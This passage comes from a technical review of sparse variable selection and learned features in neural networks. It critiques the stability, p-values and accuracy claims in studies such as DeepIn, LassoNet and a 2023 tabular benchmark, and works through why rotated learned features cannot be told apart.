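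The HIV result is weak evidence for group penalties. The lead of about three percentage points over the lasso is close to the standard error of each figure, and the lasso did better on two of the seven drugs. The network also had only one hidden neuron, so each column contained a single weight and the group lasso was the same as the ordinary lasso. According to *SelectPFN*, the guarantee for the type of decoy used applies to linear models with normal noise, so the false discovery rate of 4.3% was observed rather than guaranteed. A mutation missing from the list may still affect resistance.

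Sawaya limits false discoveries without decoys by splitting the data, under the same model y = g(Bx). A variable's scores are the network's average sensitivities to it, and they are approximately normally distributed around zero if the variable is irrelevant. The theorem allows almost any architecture after the first layer and does not require training to reach a minimum, but it excludes binary inputs and some patterns of correlation. It also assumes in its proof that training treats all directions in the input space alike, so the proof does not cover a column penalty, which singles out the original variables.

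### Fitting the network again

A third check is to repeat the whole analysis, including any initial screening or generation of random decoys, and compare the selections. Changing the starting weights shows how randomness in training affects the selection, and changing the data split shows how much it depends on which examples were used for training.

When data are scarce, the variables a network selects can depend almost entirely on its starting weights. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports a study of heat stress in corals that ranked variables by a network's gradients. Agreement between the selections from different training seeds was only 0.00 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than random selection and 1 means identical selections. A simple t-test scored 1.00, but it involves no random numbers, so this score shows only that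 the test is repeatable and not that it selected the right variables.

How one summarises the repetitions also matters. Luo and Halabi refitted their prostate cancer model on 100 random splits and displayed the variables selected in at least 10% of the fits, so a displayed variable could be absent from 90 of them. Requiring a variable to appear in every fit is much stricter, but a single unusually sparse fit can then remove many useful variables from the list. Reporting each variable's selection frequency avoids both problems.

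### The Alzheimer's genes

Tan and colleagues applied DeepIn to 295 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). The outcome was a score from 0 to 30 on a short test of mental ability. After screening cut 48,157 genes to 192, they fitted DeepIn ten times. It kept 139 genes on average (standard deviation 44) and selected 64 genes in every run.

This is far more agreement than chance would produce. If each run had picked 139 of the 192 genes at random, about seven would have appeared in all ten. But the runs drew on the same 295 people, so the agreement cannot show that the genes would matter in another group of patients. The screen, which removed more than 99% of the genes, apparently took place once, before the repetitions. If so, the comparison does not test whether that step is stable. GCRNet's selection was perfectly stable only because it kept all 192 genes in every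 run.

The p-values raise more serious doubts. Of the 64 genes, 14 have p-values above 0.05, so appearing in every run did not guarantee significance. Another 36 have p-values that round to 0.0000, while five of those 14 have p-values above 0.99. A well-calibrated test would give an irrelevant gene a p-value that high only 1% of the time, and a relevant gene less often, so we would expect fewer than one among 64. This pattern suggests that the test misjudges the noise.

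A shortage of data is a likely reason. The average fit had about 138 learned features and 139 genes, so B contained about 19,000 weights, or 65 for each person in the study. The theory requires far fewer weights than people. The simulations in which the learned-feature test performed well had 4,000 examples for ten features.

The initial screen adds to the problem. Even if none of the 48,157 genes were associated with the score, the 192 with the strongest individual associations would have p-values below about 0.004 when tested on the same people. The published p-values don't account for that search. Correcting for 64 tests alone would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0008, and 37 genes would pass. Correcting for all 48,157 would lower it to about one in a million, but the table reports only four decimal places, so it can't show which genes qualify.

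A proper test of the selection could screen and select genes in one group of people and compute the p-values in another. With 295 people, both groups would be small, but the search would no longer bias the p-values.

### Why correlated variables can replace each other

Suppose gene A accounts for 10% of the variation in a score, while gene B has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with A. In a sample of 295 people, B will correlate more strongly with the score than A does almost one time in five, by chance. A method that keeps one of the two may then choose B with little loss of predictive accuracy, and it may choose A on another split of the data.

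Averaging over more training runs does not remove this ambiguity. *GRIP2* averaged scores over several starting points in the simulations with a correlation of 0.8 and found small, inconsistent gains for the other methods. The data barely distinguish the candidate variables, so different networks can reach the same accuracy with different ones.

Sawaya and *GRIP2* both use the standard definition of relevance, which calls a variable irrelevant if it gives no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. If two genes are exact copies, each is irrelevant by this definition because the other already supplies its information, yet dropping both could ruin the predictions. The definition is therefore useful for testing whether a variable adds anything to the rest, but not for finding which biological processes matter.

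Conclusions about groups can therefore be more reliable than conclusions about individual variables. In *You Only Train Once* (2025), gene selections from three seeds shared only a modest number of genes but pointed to much the same biological processes. For the smartphone data, *GRIP2* grouped variables with correlations of about 0.9 or more before selection and kept one from each group. A report on such an analysis should list all the members of each group, since the one kept may have been chosen because of a small difference in variance.

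A selected set describes one good model among several, and its variables need not be causes. A selected gene may respond to the illness or its treatment, or it may share a cause with the outcome. It may also be a proxy for a gene that the study did not measure or the screen removed. It can then pass every check described here, because the gene that would have made it redundant is not in the data.

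### Known disease genes as evidence

Tan and colleagues also support their selection with biology, pointing to six of the 64 genes (GBA, EIF2AK3, ARSA, SCN1B, STIM1 and ALDOA) as possible contributors to Alzheimer's disease. They describe the six genes' p-values, all below 0.05, as strong evidence that the genes are involved.

The p-values add little, because 50 of the 64 genes are significant and six chosen at random would all be significant about one time in five. For EIF2AK3, the paper cites a study of variants in Alzheimer's patients. For ARSA, SCN1B, STIM1 and ALDOA, it cites works on diseases related to Parkinson's, on peptides that act on a sodium channel, and on two other genes in breast cancer. The works cited for these four genes may suggest a mechanism but are not direct evidence about Alzheimer's disease.

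The larger difficulty is that Tan and colleagues searched for supporting literature after selecting the genes. Many genes have some published connection with the brain, cell stress or metabolism, so a reader could probably find plausible stories for several genes in a random list of 64. They do not say how many of the 128 screened genes outside the list have similar connections.

The HIV test was better designed. It compared the positions each method selected with a list that other researchers had compiled beforehand, and counted both the selected positions that were on the list and those that were not. For the Alzheimer's data, one could fix a list of established disease genes in advance and count how many appear among the 64 selected genes. If 12 of the 192 screened genes were on the list, a random selection of 64 would include four of them on average, so the count would be meaningful only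 if it were well above four, such as ten.

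## Measuring the effect on predictive accuracy

Predictive accuracy needs its own test because a network can predict well even if it selects some wrong variables, or predict badly with the right ones. The natural comparison is with an unconstrained network trained on the same data. In theory, the result should depend mainly on the amount of data and the number of learned features the prediction requires.

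### When a penalty should help

In a linear regression with uncorrelated variables of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, estimating a variable's coefficient from n examples adds about 1/n to the squared prediction error. Leaving out a variable whose true coefficient is 0.05 adds 0.05², or 0.0025. Dropping that variable therefore improves predictions when there are fewer than about 400 examples and worsens them when there are more. By the same reasoning, a penalty should help when data are scarce and many variables are useless, and hurt when data are plentiful and many variables each contribute a little.

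A neural network has more to gain, because it must also learn the shape of an unknown function, and that gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose we predict the outcome at a new point from the examples within a distance h of it. If the function has smoothness b (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay within fixed bounds), its variation inside the neighbourhood causes a squared error of about h^(2b). The neighbourhood contains about nh^d examples, where d is the number of dimensions, so noise adds an error of about 1/(nh^d). A wider neighbourhood increases the first error and reduces the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(d+2b)), which gives an error of

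n^(−2b/(d+2b)).

Tan and colleagues prove that DeepIn achieves this rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors, with d equal to the smallest sufficient number of learned features. In their proof, network size replaces neighbourhood width. A larger network can approximate the function more closely but has more weights to estimate.

For n = 10,000 and b = 2, the rate is about 0.017 when d = 5 and 0.83 when d = 200. Halving the error takes about five times as many examples when d = 5 and about two million billion times as many when d = 200.

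We cannot predict a particular network's error from these numbers. The full bound divides n by the third or fifth power of its logarithm, depending on the loss. With 10,000 examples, the third power raises 0.017 to 0.32, and the fifth raises it above 1. The rate also applies to the hardest functions of a given smoothness. An unconstrained network with 200 inputs can therefore do much better than 0.83 if its first layer learns the few relevant combinations, as in Xu and Yu's experiments, or if the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface, as images are thought to do.

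In the formula, d is the number of learned features, not the number of input variables. Five learned features give the same rate whether they use six variables or all 200. Removing columns from B leaves fewer weights to estimate, but it improves the rate only if it also reduces the number of learned features.

### Testing the theory on simulated data

DeepIn's simulations support this distinction. In the additive regression with 200 input variables and five true learned features, Tan and colleagues also trained networks restricted to one, five or ten learned features, with no selection of variables. They measured error as the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared outcomes:

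| Network | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.356 | 0.366 | 0.528 |
| One learned feature | 0.324 | 0.373 | 0.492 |
| Five learned features | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.303 |
| Ten learned features | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.335 |
| DeepIn | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.287 |
| LassoNet | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.541 |
| GCRNet | 0.275 | 0.429 | 0.457 |
| DFS | 0.314 | 0.407 | 0.485 |

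Over 50 runs, the standard deviations for the unconstrained network, the five-feature network and DeepIn were all below 0.02. Restricting the network to five learned features reduced the error by 37% to 53%, even though it still used all 200 variables. DeepIn reduced it by a further 5% to 25%. Allowing ten features instead of five did little harm, but allowing only one lost most of the benefit.

The methods that only select variables had mixed results. GCRNet's error was 23% lower than the unconstrained network's when inputs were uncorrelated, but 17% higher at a correlation of 0.1. LassoNet had its lowest error at a correlation of 0.1, even though it kept the largest share of irrelevant variables there. All four of DeepIn's simulated settings had only five or ten true learned features, which is where a row penalty should do best.

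### Smaller networks at a small cost

Real data sets with many examples leave less room for improvement. Scardapane and colleagues compared the sparse group lasso with ordinary weight decay on three large data sets, averaging over 25 runs:

| Data set | Examples | Test accuracy, weight decay | Test accuracy, sparse group lasso | Hidden neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor signals | 58,508 | 98% | 97% | 87 → 50 |
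| MNIST | 70,000 | 98% | 97% | 655 → 146 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 84% | 83% | 115 → 57 |

On MNIST, the penalty removed more than three quarters of the hidden neurons, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The published accuracies have no spreads and are rounded to whole percentages, so each true drop could be anywhere between almost zero and almost two points.

Accuracy on the training examples also fell, by one point on the first two data sets and two on the third. A penalty that reduces overfitting should lower training accuracy and raise test accuracy. Here the networks with weight decay were at most one point more accurate on the training examples than on the test examples, so there was little overfitting to reduce. The benefit was smaller networks, but they did not reliably train faster. On MNIST, training took 93 seconds instead of 81.

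In the smaller test on 1,797 images of digits, accuracy hardly differed between the penalties once λ was 0.001 or less. At 0.001, the sparse group lasso had already removed about four fifths of the connections. A moderate penalty can thus leave accuracy almost unchanged, and plotting accuracy against λ shows where it starts to fall.

### The price of keeping 50 variables

Lemhadri and colleagues tested LassoNet by keeping exactly 50 variables in each of six data sets and retraining a one-hidden-layer network on them. They treated the accuracy with all variables as an upper bound. Retraining from scratch removes the shrinkage caused by the penalty, so the remaining loss of accuracy comes mainly from discarding variables.

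The loss of accuracy varied widely across datasets. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 88.5% on spoken letters (617 variables), from 92.8% to 87.3% on MNIST, and from 83.3% to 80.0% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. On smartphone motion signals it fell only from 85.3% to 84.9%, although LassoNet discarded 511 of the 561 variables. On photographs of 20 objects it fell from 99.6% to 99.1%, a difference of one or two pictures in a test set of about 288.

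LassoNet matched or beat the three other selection methods on every data set, but Lemhadri and colleagues don't report the variation in accuracy, and some of the margins are small. On MNIST it tied with principal feature analysis, which chooses pixels without using the digit labels, at 87.3%. When only 50 pixels can be chosen, spreading them sensibly over the image may matter more than knowing which digits they distinguish.

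### DeepIn on real data

Tan and colleagues compared DeepIn with an unconstrained network on four real data sets. This table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs, with prediction error in the first two rows and accuracy in the last two:

| Data set | Unconstrained | DeepIn | LassoNet | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 0.431 ± 0.110 | 0.416 ± 0.059 | 0.610 ± 0.165 | 0.811 ± 0.059 |
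| BlogFeedback | 0.424 ± 0.011 | 0.363 ± 0.004 | 0.492 ± 0.023 | 0.565 ± 0.024 |
| MNIST | 95.8% ± 0.5 | 97.3% ± 0.1 | 95.1% ± 0.9 | 95.3% ± 1.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 88.7% ± 0.3 | 89.2% ± 0.2 | 84.1% ± 1.7 | 87.9% ± 0.7 |

The improvement on BlogFeedback is many times larger than the variation between runs. On the Alzheimer's data, the typical error was 2.30 instead of 2.35 points on a 30-point test of mental ability, a difference well within the variation between runs. On FashionMNIST, DeepIn classified about 46 more of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, a gap that might narrow or reverse on another test set.

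The paper's headline claim is that DeepIn reduces error on the Alzheimer's data by 30.26% compared with methods such as DFS, LassoNet and GCRNet. That figure matches the average reduction against six alternatives, which are those three methods and three networks restricted to 10, 100 or 150 learned features. The average leaves out the unconstrained network, which did better than all six. DeepIn's reduction against that network is 3.5%. On BlogFeedback, the average reduction against the six alternatives is 19.65%, and the reduction against the unconstrained network is 14.3%.

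The Alzheimer's errors may also be too low for every method. If the initial gene screen used all 295 people, data from the test set influenced which genes were chosen. This leak would favour networks that keep all 192 genes, because each gene would look useful in the test set too. A fair test would repeat the screen within each training set.

On MNIST, the unconstrained network is a weak baseline. Its accuracy of 95.8% is about two points below the 98% that Scardapane and colleagues reported in 2016 for a network with weight decay, and DeepIn's 97.3% is also below that figure. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because Tan and colleagues used the standard test set, whose writers do not appear in the training set, while a random split like the one used in 2016 can put the same person's digits in both sets. Even so, better training might have improved the baseline and reduced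 DeepIn's advantage.

The error rate gives another reason for caution. With b = 2, reducing BlogFeedback's 280 dimensions to DeepIn's 11 learned features lowers the rate from 0.86 to 0.06, so a clear improvement is expected. Going from 192 to 138 on the Alzheimer's data lowers it only from 0.89 to 0.85, and going from 784 to 332 on MNIST lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.88. Yet DeepIn made 35% fewer mistakes than the unconstrained network on MNIST. The number of learned features cannot easily explain that, so the remaining explanations are the penalties on the later layers, the extra matrix or the weak baseline.

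DeepIn changes all of these at once. On BlogFeedback, a network restricted to ten learned features, with no variable selection, had an error of 0.401, about a third of the way from the unconstrained network's error to DeepIn's. Adding B without its row and column penalties, and changing nothing else, would show what the penalties contribute. *NIMO* (2025), which presents an interpretable nonlinear model, includes this kind of test on synthetic data. Removing the group penalty from the first layer of its network worsened performance, and the network began to use two variables that played no part in generating the outcome.

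### Why LassoNet and DFS lost accuracy on images

LassoNet and DFS were less accurate than the unconstrained network on both image data sets. Tan and colleagues suggest that both methods rely too heavily on the assumption that only a few variables matter. A single pixel carries little information about a picture, and the useful information is in combinations of pixels, such as lines, shapes and textures. DeepIn can combine many pixels into each learned feature, so it kept more pixels than LassoNet (457 versus 413 on MNIST, and 716 versus 541 on FashionMNIST) but fewer learned features.

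This is a good reason not to discard many pixels, but it does not fully explain the results. LassoNet's hidden layers can combine the pixels it keeps as freely as any other network. Its training also starts from a dense network and raises λ gradually, so the path includes models that use nearly every pixel. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out pictures should therefore let LassoNet do about as well as the unconstrained network, even when selection has no benefit. A shortfall of 4.7 points on FashionMNIST suggests a problem with tuning or shrinkage as well. Retraining on the selected pixels, which Lemhadri and colleagues recommend when accuracy is the goal, might recover some of the loss.

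### A benchmark with added variables

The studies above come from researchers testing their own methods, each with its own baseline. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, compared several group penalties under the same conditions. They took 12 data sets and added one of three kinds of variable:

- random noise;
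- corrupted copies of original variables, half signal and half noise, which have a correlation of about 0.7 with the originals;
- products of pairs of original variables, which may contain useful information.

The added variables made up either 50% or 75% of the total. Each method ranked all the variables, and a new network was trained on the top k, where k was the number of original variables. This design tests only the ranking. Training a new network removes the effect of shrinkage, and because k is fixed, the results don't measure whether a method can find the right number of variables.

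The benchmark also introduced *Deep Lasso*, which penalises a variable's influence on the loss instead of its first-layer weights. For each variable j, let sⱼ be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to that variable, one for each training example. Training minimises

average loss + λ (‖s₁‖ + … + ‖s_d‖),

where d is the number of input variables, and the final lengths give the ranking. If an example's loss is ½(f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the prediction and y is the outcome, the slope is the prediction error times the slope of f. A variable therefore has a low penalty if changing it hardly changes the predictions, or if the network already fits the examples closely. In a linear regression, applying the same penalty to the slopes of f instead of the loss gives the ordinary lasso.

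Deep Lasso avoids the scaling loophole because shifting scale between layers does not change the predictions, so the slopes and the penalty also stay the same. It takes more computation, because training must differentiate an expression that already contains derivatives. It also needs a ranking and a cut-off to select features, since a small slope does not produce a column of zeros.

For an ordinary feed-forward network with 75% added variables, the average ranks over the 12 data sets were as follows (lower is better, and methods without a statistically significant difference from the best share first place):

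| Selection method | Random noise | Corrupted copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| Test of each variable separately | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| First-layer group lasso | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive group lasso | 4.33 | 4.92 | 2.67 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

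Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees and rank variables by how much they improve the trees' splits.

With random noise, selecting variables with the first-layer group lasso improved the network's results on all 12 data sets, by an average of 3.4 percentage points on the eight classification tasks. With products, which can be informative, it improved results on seven data sets and worsened them on five. This fits the simple regression example, in which dropping variables helps when they contain mostly noise and can hurt when they contain information.

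The benefit also depended on which network used the selected variables. With 50% random noise, the group lasso raised classification accuracy by an average of 1.4 points for the feed-forward network and 0.6 points for a transformer, a network that uses attention to weigh the variables against one another. Most of the transformer's gain came from a single data set. Cherepanova and colleagues found that even without selection, the transformer was about as robust to noise variables as XGBoost, so it had less to gain.

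The group lasso did poorly at removing noise compared with the tree-based methods. Its worst result was on a data set of hand gestures in which 75% of the variables were noise. Only 23% of the variables it ranked highest were original ones, slightly fewer than a random choice would give, while random forests chose only original variables. Networks using the group lasso's selection had an accuracy of 43%, compared with 61% using the random forests' selection and 42% without selection. Deep Lasso also failed to separate the noise from the original variables on this data set.

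The adaptive group lasso ranked ahead of the plain version in five of the six comparisons using the feed-forward network, but behind it in all three using the transformer. Being better at removing irrelevant variables therefore did not reliably improve its predictions, although fixing k hid part of that advantage. LassoNet may have been at a disadvantage because it used its own automatic tuning, while most other methods were tuned over 100 rounds for the final network's accuracy.

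Ranks can also make small differences look large. With corrupted copies, Deep Lasso had an average rank of 1.42, compared with 3.25 for the group lasso, but its average lead on the classification tasks was only about 0.6 points. The benchmark paper also introduced Deep Lasso, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

### Later benchmarks

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, tested 15 selection methods on 71 data sets with five prediction models, two of them neural networks. It included lasso regression but not LassoNet, Deep Lasso or the group lasso for neural networks. Two tree-based methods and the F-test, which examines each variable separately, offered the best combinations of accuracy and speed. The benchmark compared each method with a random selection of the same number of variables, so the results help in choosing a method but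 do not show whether selecting variables is better than using them all.

The F-test also did well at rejecting irrelevant variables, but the only irrelevant variables in that experiment were independent random noise. In the 2023 benchmark, testing each variable separately was among the better methods with random noise but one of the worst with corrupted copies and products. A quick test may be enough to remove pure noise, but it is a poor guide when the variables overlap.

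The 2023 benchmark also has weaknesses. Only one of its 12 data sets would meet the criteria that Schäfer and colleagues used. Those criteria exclude simulated data, such as the benchmark's particle physics set, and data with fewer than ten variables, such as its California house prices.

Random selection is a useful control for any claim that a small set of variables preserves accuracy. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) trained random forests to distinguish nine classes using gene activity in single lung cells. A small random subset of the genes came within 5% of the accuracy of the full set, so a selection method that did equally well would not show that its genes were more predictive than random ones. On two other data sets, one of texts and one of chemical compounds, random subsets could not match the full set. The equivalent control for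 DeepIn's Alzheimer's genes would be a network trained on 139 genes drawn at random from the 192.

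## Reading the learned features

A list of selected variables shows which inputs a network uses but not how it combines them. The rows of B give the first step of that combination, and Tan and colleagues call DeepIn self-interpretable partly because each row is a simple weighted sum. But as the first section showed, the data alone do not determine the rows, so the meaning of a row depends on which version of B the penalties favour.

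### A row as a weighted sum

In the learned feature 2x₁ − x₃ from the first section, raising x₁ by one unit raises the feature by 2, and raising x₃ by one unit lowers it by 1. These weights depend on the units of measurement. If x₁ is a mass and its units change from kilograms to grams, its weight in the row changes from 2 to 0.002. Comparing weights within a row therefore makes sense only if the variables are on a common scale, for example after dividing each one by its standard deviation.

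Tan and colleagues liken this reading to that of a linear model, but in a linear model a weight also gives the change in the prediction. In g(Bx), it gives only the change in the learned feature. The effect of a small change in variable j on the prediction is

(slope of g for feature 1) × B₁ⱼ + (slope of g for feature 2) × B₂ⱼ + …,

and the slopes differ from one example to the next. If g squares the feature 2x₁ − x₃, raising x₁ increases the prediction when the feature is positive and decreases it when the feature is negative. A positive weight in B does not mean that the variable raises the outcome.

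### Different rows, same predictions

Suppose the three input variables are rainfall in June, July and August, and a network has learned two features:

u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₂ + x₃.

These are easy to name as early-summer and late-summer rainfall. Suppose also that the network predicts u² − v². Now replace the two features with

s = (u + v)/√2 = (x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/√2 and t = (u − v)/√2 = (x₁ − x₃)/√2.

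The first new feature is a summer total that counts July twice, and the second is the difference between June and August. Since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v) = 2st, a network that computes 2st from the new features makes the same prediction as the original for every input. The original network describes the outcome as a difference of two squares and the new one describes it as a product, and no amount of data can show which description is right.

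The same exchange is possible in any network of this form. Let W be the first matrix of g, so that the next layer receives WBx. A *rotation* of the learned features is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. (This definition includes reflections, which can reverse the sign of a feature.) Then

WBx = (WQᵀ)(QB)x,

so replacing B with QB and W with WQᵀ changes nothing that the later layers receive. Any other invertible matrix would also work, with its inverse in place of Qᵀ, but rotations leave more of the training objective unchanged.

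A single learned feature can be rotated only by changing its sign. If the network in Xu and Yu's experiment had kept only one row, that row's weights would have had to be in the true proportions, 1 to −2, to reproduce the outcome exactly. With two or more rows, other rotations are possible, so the individual rows need not show those proportions.

### The column penalty cannot tell them apart

A rotation turns a column b of B into Qb, and

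‖Qb‖² = bᵀQᵀQb = bᵀb = ‖b‖².

Every column keeps its length, so the column penalty is the same for B and QB, whatever the penalty strength. A zero column also stays zero, which is why the selection of input variables does not depend on the rotation. The rainfall features show the difference between columns and rows:

| Learned feature | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
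| v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| s | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| t | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The columns have lengths 1, 1.41 and 1 in both versions, but the row lengths add up to 2.83 for u and v and 2.73 for s and t. If nothing else in the objective changes, the row penalty therefore favours s and t, the pair that is harder to name.

### The row penalty favours perpendicular rows

For two rows, a little geometry explains this result. Let their lengths be a and b and the angle between them θ. A rotation of the learned features changes all three, but it preserves the sum of the squared weights, a² + b², and the area of the parallelogram that the rows span, ab sin θ. The row penalty therefore satisfies

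(a + b)² = (a² + b²) + 2 × area / sin θ,

which is smallest when sin θ = 1, that is, when the rows are perpendicular. In the example, a² + b² is 4 and the area is √3, so the minimum is √(4 + 2√3), or 2.73. The penalty is largest when the two rows have equal length, as u and v do. Of all the rotations of this pair, the readable one has the highest row penalty.

The lengths of the rows, once a rotation has made them perpendicular, are the *singular values* of B. The minimum of the row penalty over all rotations is their sum, for any number of rows. To prove this, let G = BBᵀ, whose entries are the dot products of the rows, and let H be its square root, the symmetric matrix with H² = G and no negative eigenvalues. The squared length of row k is

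Gₖₖ = Hₖ₁² + Hₖ₂² + … ≥ Hₖₖ²,

so the row lengths add up to at least the sum of the diagonal entries of H. That sum equals the sum of the singular values, and no rotation changes it. The two sides are equal only when H has no nonzero entries off the diagonal, which means that the rows are mutually perpendicular. Some rotation always achieves this.

This property makes the row penalty useful for counting features. Suppose B has a third, redundant row, u + v. The three row lengths add up to 5.28. The best rotation produces two perpendicular rows of lengths 3 and 1 and a row of zeros, for a total of 4. The zero row can be deleted, which leaves the correct number of features, but the two remaining rows are multiples of s and t rather than u and v.

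Perpendicular rows are sometimes the readable ones. Two features with no variables in common are always perpendicular, so mixing them raises the row penalty if their lengths differ. If their lengths are equal, mixing them leaves the penalty unchanged, so x₁ and x₂ have the same penalty as (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Features that overlap, such as two biological processes involving some of the same genes, are the most likely to be mixed. When two rows of equal length have a cosine of 0.5, like u and v, rotating them to be perpendicular lowers the row penalty by 3.4%. At a cosine of 0.9, the reduction is 15%.

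In *Convex Multi-Task Feature Learning*, Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil proved the same identity for a model that learns many linear prediction tasks at once from shared features. Their penalty acts on the weights leaving each feature, as in the extended method of Ho and colleagues. They assumed that the features are perpendicular and showed that learning both the features and their weights is then equivalent to a convex problem.

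In one simulation by Argyriou and colleagues, the true features were five of the input variables, and each task had only five training examples. The method could learn any perpendicular combinations of the inputs, yet its features came closer to the five variables as the number of tasks increased to 200. This was partly because the researchers drew the tasks' weights independently, with a different variance for each variable, so with many tasks the five rows of weights were nearly perpendicular and had different lengths. The penalty singles out the true features under these conditions, which overlapping features like u and v would not meet.

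### When rotation has a cost

The comparison between 2.83 and 2.73 assumes that the rest of the network can compensate for the rotation without increasing its own penalty. This is true under squared weight decay. If a neuron in the next layer has weights p and q on two learned features, a rotation changes p and q but not p² + q², so which rotation has the lowest total penalty depends only on the row penalty.

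An entrywise penalty on g generally does change when s and t replace u and v. Four of DeepIn's squared ReLU neurons can compute u² − v² by receiving u, −u, v and −v, and the absolute values of their incoming weights add up to 4. With s and t, each neuron must combine both features with weights of ±0.71, which raises the sum to 5.66. The readable pair, u and v, therefore has an entrywise sum 1.66 lower, though the term weighted by λ₁ is 0.10 higher. Its total penalty is lower if the coefficient of the entrywise penalty is more than about 6% of λ₁.

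An entrywise penalty on g favours features that the next layer can use one at a time, whether or not a person would have chosen them. If the outcome were instead 2uv, which is large when early and late summer are both wet, it would equal s² − t². The neurons with the lowest penalty would then be those that receive s, −s, t and −t, so both penalties would favour the pair that is harder to read.

In DeepIn, rotating Bx incurs no penalty while the search sets λ₁ and λ₂, because g is not penalized at that stage. Later, only the entrywise term penalizes rotation, since the depth term omits the matrix that multiplies Bx. If the search sets λ₃ or λ₄ to zero, rotation is never penalized.

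### DeepIn's normalisation

Tan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and their significance tests rely on a normalisation meant to select one version of B by convention. The rules on row length and sign remove real ambiguities. The third rule, which requires the singular values to be positive and in decreasing order, excludes very little, because any matrix with independent rows has positive singular values and one can always list them in that order.

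If the rule forbids tied singular values, it excludes even the matrices that the row penalty favours. Perpendicular rows of length 1 have singular values that all equal 1, so s and t fail the rule after scaling. The readable pair u and v passes, but so does the mixed pair u and s.

The uniqueness result that Tan and colleagues cite is for additive models, in which each learned feature has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves. There, a rotation usually has visible consequences. For example,

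u³ + v³ = (s³ + 3st²)/√2,

and the term st² mixes the two new features, so no sum of a curve in s and a curve in t can reproduce it. An additive model would have to use u and v. (Squares are an exception, because u² + v² = s² + t².) DeepIn's g can contain products of features, so it can use either pair.

Even a convention that left only one B would make the rows reproducible but not necessarily meaningful, because the choice of convention can be arbitrary. For example, under the sign rule, the second feature is June minus August if the columns are ordered June, July, August, but August minus June if that order is reversed. Scaling each row to length 1 also removes any information in its length.

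Tan and colleagues attribute their test's low power for the ninth and tenth simulated features to small singular values, which grew with the sample size. The explanation is plausible, but each singular value belongs to one of a set of mutually perpendicular directions, so it describes a particular row only if the rows are perpendicular. A feature with small weights in B can also matter a great deal if g multiplies it by a large number.

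### Would an entrywise penalty on B help?

In the rainfall example, the entrywise penalty on B that Tan and colleagues suggest would help. The absolute weights add up to 4 for u and v and to 4.24 for s and t, and no other rotation of the pair has a total below 4. With squared weight decay on g, the readable pair, u and v, has the lowest combined penalty on B once the entrywise strength exceeds about 40% of λ₁. Below that, s and t have the lowest. A slight rotation away from either pair raises the combined penalty, so training could stop at either one, and which one it reaches may depend on the starting weights.

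The entrywise penalty favours features made from few variables, which are quicker to read but are not always the right concepts. Consider two verbal test scores, x₁ and x₂, and two mathematics scores, x₃ and x₄. A psychologist might want one feature for overall performance and another for the difference between the subjects:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 and (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2.

The absolute weights of the overall performance and difference features add up to 4. Rotating these features gives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₃ + x₄)/√2, whose absolute weights total 2.83, so the penalty on absolute weights would replace the original pair with a verbal and a mathematical feature. All four rows have length 1, so the row penalty has no influence here. Both pairs are sensible descriptions, and a psychologist would have to choose between them on other grounds. In images, a recognisable shape may involve dozens of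 pixels, so a preference for few variables could break up features that a person would recognise.

### Learning the space instead of the rows

Another response is to treat the space the features span as the result, rather than individual rows. In *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, Follain and Bach (2024) train a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron learns its own response curve. They offer a column penalty for selecting variables or, separately, a penalty on the sum of the singular values for learning features. The second penalty has the same value for B and QB, so it limits the number of features without favouring any version of them. After training, a singular value decomposition describes the space with a set of perpendicular features.

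The comparison used three kinds of simulated data, with 20 data sets of each kind. Each data set had 214 training examples and 20 input variables, and the outcome was a sum of sine curves plus noise. The column penalty predicted best when the outcome depended on five of the variables, and the singular-value penalty predicted best when it depended on five randomly chosen directions, which are combinations of the variables. The choice made little difference when all 20 variables mattered equally. On the first two kinds of data, predictions improved further with versions of both penalties that apply less shrinkage to large values. The best penalty therefore depends on whether the outcome follows the original variables or combinations of them, which an analyst rarely knows beforehand.

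Follain and Bach also score the learned features in a way that ignores rotation. For k true features, numbering no more than half the input variables, the score is

1 − ‖P − P̂‖² / (2k),

where P and P̂ are the matrices that project any input onto the true and the learned space, and ‖P − P̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If the true features are x₁ and x₂ among four variables and a network learns x₁ and x₃, it scores 0.5. Learning s and t in place of u and v has no effect on the projection and would count as a perfect result. This is a fair test of what data can reveal, but a high score is no evidence that anyone could name the features. The same comparison is useful between two training runs, whose rows may look unrelated even when they span the same space.

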